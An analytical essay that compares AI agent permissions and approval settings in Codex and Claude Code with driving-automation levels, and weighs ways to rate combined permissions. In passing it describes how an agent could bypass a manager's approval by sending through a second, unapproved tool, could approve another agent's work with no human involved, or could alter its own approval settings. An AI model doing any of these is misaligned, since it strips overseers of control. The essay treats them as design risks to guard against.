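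A permission lets an agent act, but a human may still have to approve each action. A lane centering system that is engaged and active steers without the driver approving each adjustment. A permission is therefore more like a driving feature that is available than one that is active.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate settings for permissions and approvals in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when it has to ask first. The table shows some of the combinations OpenAI lists.

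| Setting | What Codex can do without approval | When it needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, approvals off | Read files | Never asks |
| Read-only, approvals on | Read files | To edit files, run commands or use the network |
| Automatic | Read and edit files and run commands in the project's workspace | To edit files elsewhere or use the network |
| Automatic with auto-review | The same as "Automatic" | The same, but a reviewing agent answers eligible requests |
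| Full access | Anything, with no sandbox | Never asks |

With approvals off, Codex never involves its user while it works, whether it has read-only or full access. Full access just lets it do much more. Turning on auto-review takes decisions away from the user without changing the sandbox. Codex's permissions and the user's role can therefore change independently.

The first of two good replies is that a manager hands over some work to the agent even when approving each action. If the manager only has to accept a finished email, the agent has taken over composing and sending it, much as a car takes over steering from a driver who still supervises. This supports part of the premise, but the manager still decides whether to send the email.

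An approval step also gives the human more control than ordinary supervision does. A Level 2 car steers first and the driver corrects it afterwards, whereas the agent has to wait for approval before it acts. The closest equivalent in J3016 is a parking feature that works only while the driver, standing outside the car, holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops. But the driver is only allowing the manoeuvre to continue, not approving each turn of the wheel in advance.

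The second reply is that one setting in real products often both grants access and removes an approval. Codex's automatic setting requires approval for network access because the network is outside the sandbox. If the user changed the sandbox to include the network, Codex would presumably no longer require that approval. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write "allow rules", which let chosen commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can.

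Those users did give up a decision when they gave permission, but that was because of how the rule worked, not because the agent had gained a tool. The premise is true only of permissions that let an agent do something a human previously did or decided. The conclusion holds only when the permissions together leave the human with less to do than any one of them would.

### Three ways to rate a set of permissions

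A reviewer who wants to rate an agent with several permissions could:

- take the highest level that any single permission has;
- add the levels of all the permissions;
- list the parts of the job that no longer need a human.

The first two methods require a level for each permission. The table below uses Reavis's scale. At Level 1, the agent needs approval each time it uses the permission. At Level 3, it can use the permission freely within set limits. At Level 4, the permission has a broad scope and only general monitoring. Reavis designed the levels for whole systems, but left open whether one system could be at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others.

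The monthly report job consists of writing the report, accepting the file, sending the email and accepting the email. "File access" covers both reading and writing.

| Permissions | Highest level | Sum of levels | Parts that no longer need the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access and email, both with approval | 1 | 2 | Writing and sending |
| File access and email, neither with approval | 3 | 6 | All four |
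| File access without approval, email with approval | 3 | 4 | Writing, accepting the file and sending |
| File access without approval, two email tools with approval | 3 | 5 | Writing, accepting the file and sending |
| File access without approval, one email tool with approval and one without | 3 | 7 | All four |
| Permission to run any command, without approval | 4 | 4 | All four, and parts of many other jobs |
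| Two agents sharing a folder, one able to write files and the other to send email, neither with approval | 3 | 6 | All four, if the second agent starts by itself |

The row about running any command is for a computer that is logged in to the manager's email account. If it isn't logged in, the manager might still have to send the report.

### Taking the highest level

This method is simple, and a duplicate tool doesn't raise the rating. It also keeps a long list of harmless permissions from hiding a powerful one. But it can't account for permissions that combine into a higher level, because it never rates a set above its highest member. Applied to cars, it would rate adaptive cruise control with lane centering at Level 1.

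It also leaves out what probably matters most to the manager, which is whether the agent's emails need approval. An agent with free use of the folder is at Level 3 either way. If approval is required, the manager sees every email before the client does; otherwise the client may be the first to notice a mistake.

### Adding the levels

The sum rises when the agent gains a second email tool with the same approval step, although the manager's work stays the same. Counting reading and writing as separate permissions would raise it again without changing the agent. The agent that works without approval scores 6, but Reavis's scale ends at Level 5. Reavis reserves that level for systems that can set their own goals and doesn't consider it suitable for businesses.

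Under the sum, permission to run any command also scores lower (4 points) than file access plus email (6 points). The broader permission looks safer because it is a single item on the list.

As with J3016's levels, the numbers aren't quantities, so their sum has no fixed meaning. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns about this in the documentation for AIVSS, its system for scoring the risks of AI agents.

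Companies do sometimes add scores for agents, though the scores measure risk rather than autonomy. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* gives a formula for a "parent" agent that delegates work to "child" agents:

parent's score = parent's own risk + average risk of its children

Averaging the children's risks stops the score from growing just because there are many children, but it also means that adding a harmless child can lower the score. Suppose the parent's own risk is 3 and its only child has a risk of 4, for a total of 7. If the parent gains a second child with a risk of 0, the average falls to 2 and the total to 5, even though the parent can still do everything it could before. The formula also only applies to a parent and its children, so it doesn't cover two agents that only share a folder.

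### Listing the parts that no longer need a human

The third method gives sensible answers in every row. A second email tool changes nothing if it has the same approval step as the first. If it has none, the agent can bypass the manager's approval by sending the report through the new tool. This differs from driving, where a second feature on the same axis never changes the level.

For the two agents, the answer depends on what starts the second one. If the manager has to tell the second agent that a new report is ready, the manager still has a chance to read the report first. If the second agent checks the folder every hour, neither agent needs the manager.

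The question has to be about humans, because agents can approve one another's work. Feng and colleagues count an AI agent as a "user" if it makes the initial request. If the writing agent asked the emailing agent to send the report and then approved the email, the writing agent would count as the user who approved it, but the manager would have no part in the decision.

This method is also the closest to the driving rule, because both consider what is left for the human. There is one important difference, however, which shows up if copying the report into an email counts as a separate part of the job:

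- With file access alone, the agent writes the report, and the manager copies and sends it.
- With email access alone, the manager writes the report and copies it into the agent's instructions, and the agent sends it.
- With both and no approval steps, the agent writes, copies and sends the report.

If the agent has only the files permission, a human still has to do the copying and sending. If it has only the email permission, a human still has to do the writing and copying. With both permissions, the agent needs no human for any of these parts, because it can carry the text from one tool to the other. Copying is the only part that needs a human in both single-permission cases, so taking the overlap would wrongly predict that the manager still has to copy the report.

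Cars have no equivalent of the copying step. A driver using only adaptive cruise control does everything except control the speed, and a driver using only lane centering does everything except steer. A driver using both features still has to do only the tasks that both of these drivers do. One can therefore work out the driver's role by considering each feature separately, but one has to consider an agent's permissions together to work out what is left for its user. In this example, the argument's conclusion is true, and combining the permissions removes more human work than one would predict from the driving rule.

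The method has two drawbacks. It produces a list rather than a number, and somebody has to know the job well enough to write that list. A company with hundreds of agents may prefer a label, and Reavis worries that giving one system several levels could make a framework unwieldy. Such a company could still use the lists to choose the labels.

The list doesn't measure risk either. Reavis notes that an agent with Level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions is very different from one with the same autonomy over financial transactions, and suggests setting controls for each combination of autonomy level and capability. For payments, the controls might be approval of every transaction at Level 1 and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3.

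Some people would include such differences in autonomy itself. VentureBeat's article describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework that rates drones and robots on their independence from humans, the complexity of their mission and the complexity of their environment. Falconer concludes that an agent sorting files in one folder is less autonomous than one doing a complex task across the open internet, even under the same supervision. The disagreement is partly about words, but combining all three in one rating would make it harder to tell whether an agent had been given a harder job or its user had stopped checking it.

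### Where combinations stop

Combining motion control features cannot raise a car above Level 2 because motion control has only two parts. Once both are automated, a third driver support feature has no other direction of motion to control.

Permissions have no comparable stopping point. The manager could add access to the calendar, then the accounting software, then the company's bank account, and each addition might remove another piece of someone's work. An agent that already produces and sends the report without help can't take over more of that job, but further permissions can let it take on other jobs, including deciding which jobs to do.

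If a manager must approve every use of every tool, giving the agent another tool won't remove the manager's decisions, however many tools it already has. This works only if the agent can't change the approval settings. OpenAI guards against such changes in Codex's default workspace mode by making certain folders read-only, even though Codex can edit other files in the workspace. One is ".codex", which is also the name of the folder where users keep their Codex settings.

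Car designers don't need to add a barrier like this to keep adaptive cruise control and lane centering at Level 2, because driver support features can't take over the driver's duty to watch the road, no matter how many the driver switches on.

### Who supervises

Level 2 by definition makes the driver the supervisor, even if the driver neglects the role, but a set of agent permissions doesn't make anyone the supervisor. An agent with file access and email might have a user who approves every action, or it might run unattended. OpenAI lets users turn off approval prompts in any sandbox mode. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, though the user may still be watching the screen.

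An agent scale can include a supervisor, as Reavis does at Levels 1 and 2, where a human must approve each action or plan. A reviewer then has to check that the approval step exists before assigning the level, and can't count two permissions, call the result "Level 2" and infer from that label that someone is supervising.

With agents, it can also be unclear whose settings determine the human's role. A carmaker assigns a driving feature's level, and temporary supervision doesn't change it. J3016 still classes a feature as Level 4 when it is tested with a safety driver on board, because the company intends to produce a Level 4 feature. An agent's maker may choose a default, but the user's employer can often override it, and the user may be able to change it during a session. In Claude Code, the user can switch modes with a single keyboard shortcut, unless an administrator has turned a mode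 off.

When someone does add an approval step, it can be a stronger safeguard than a Level 2 driver. The manager can spend an hour reading an email, while a driver may have a second or two to react. If the manager is on holiday and the agent needs approval to send the report, the email stays unsent. Makers of Level 2 cars may also design them to brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising, but the definition of Level 2 doesn't require it.
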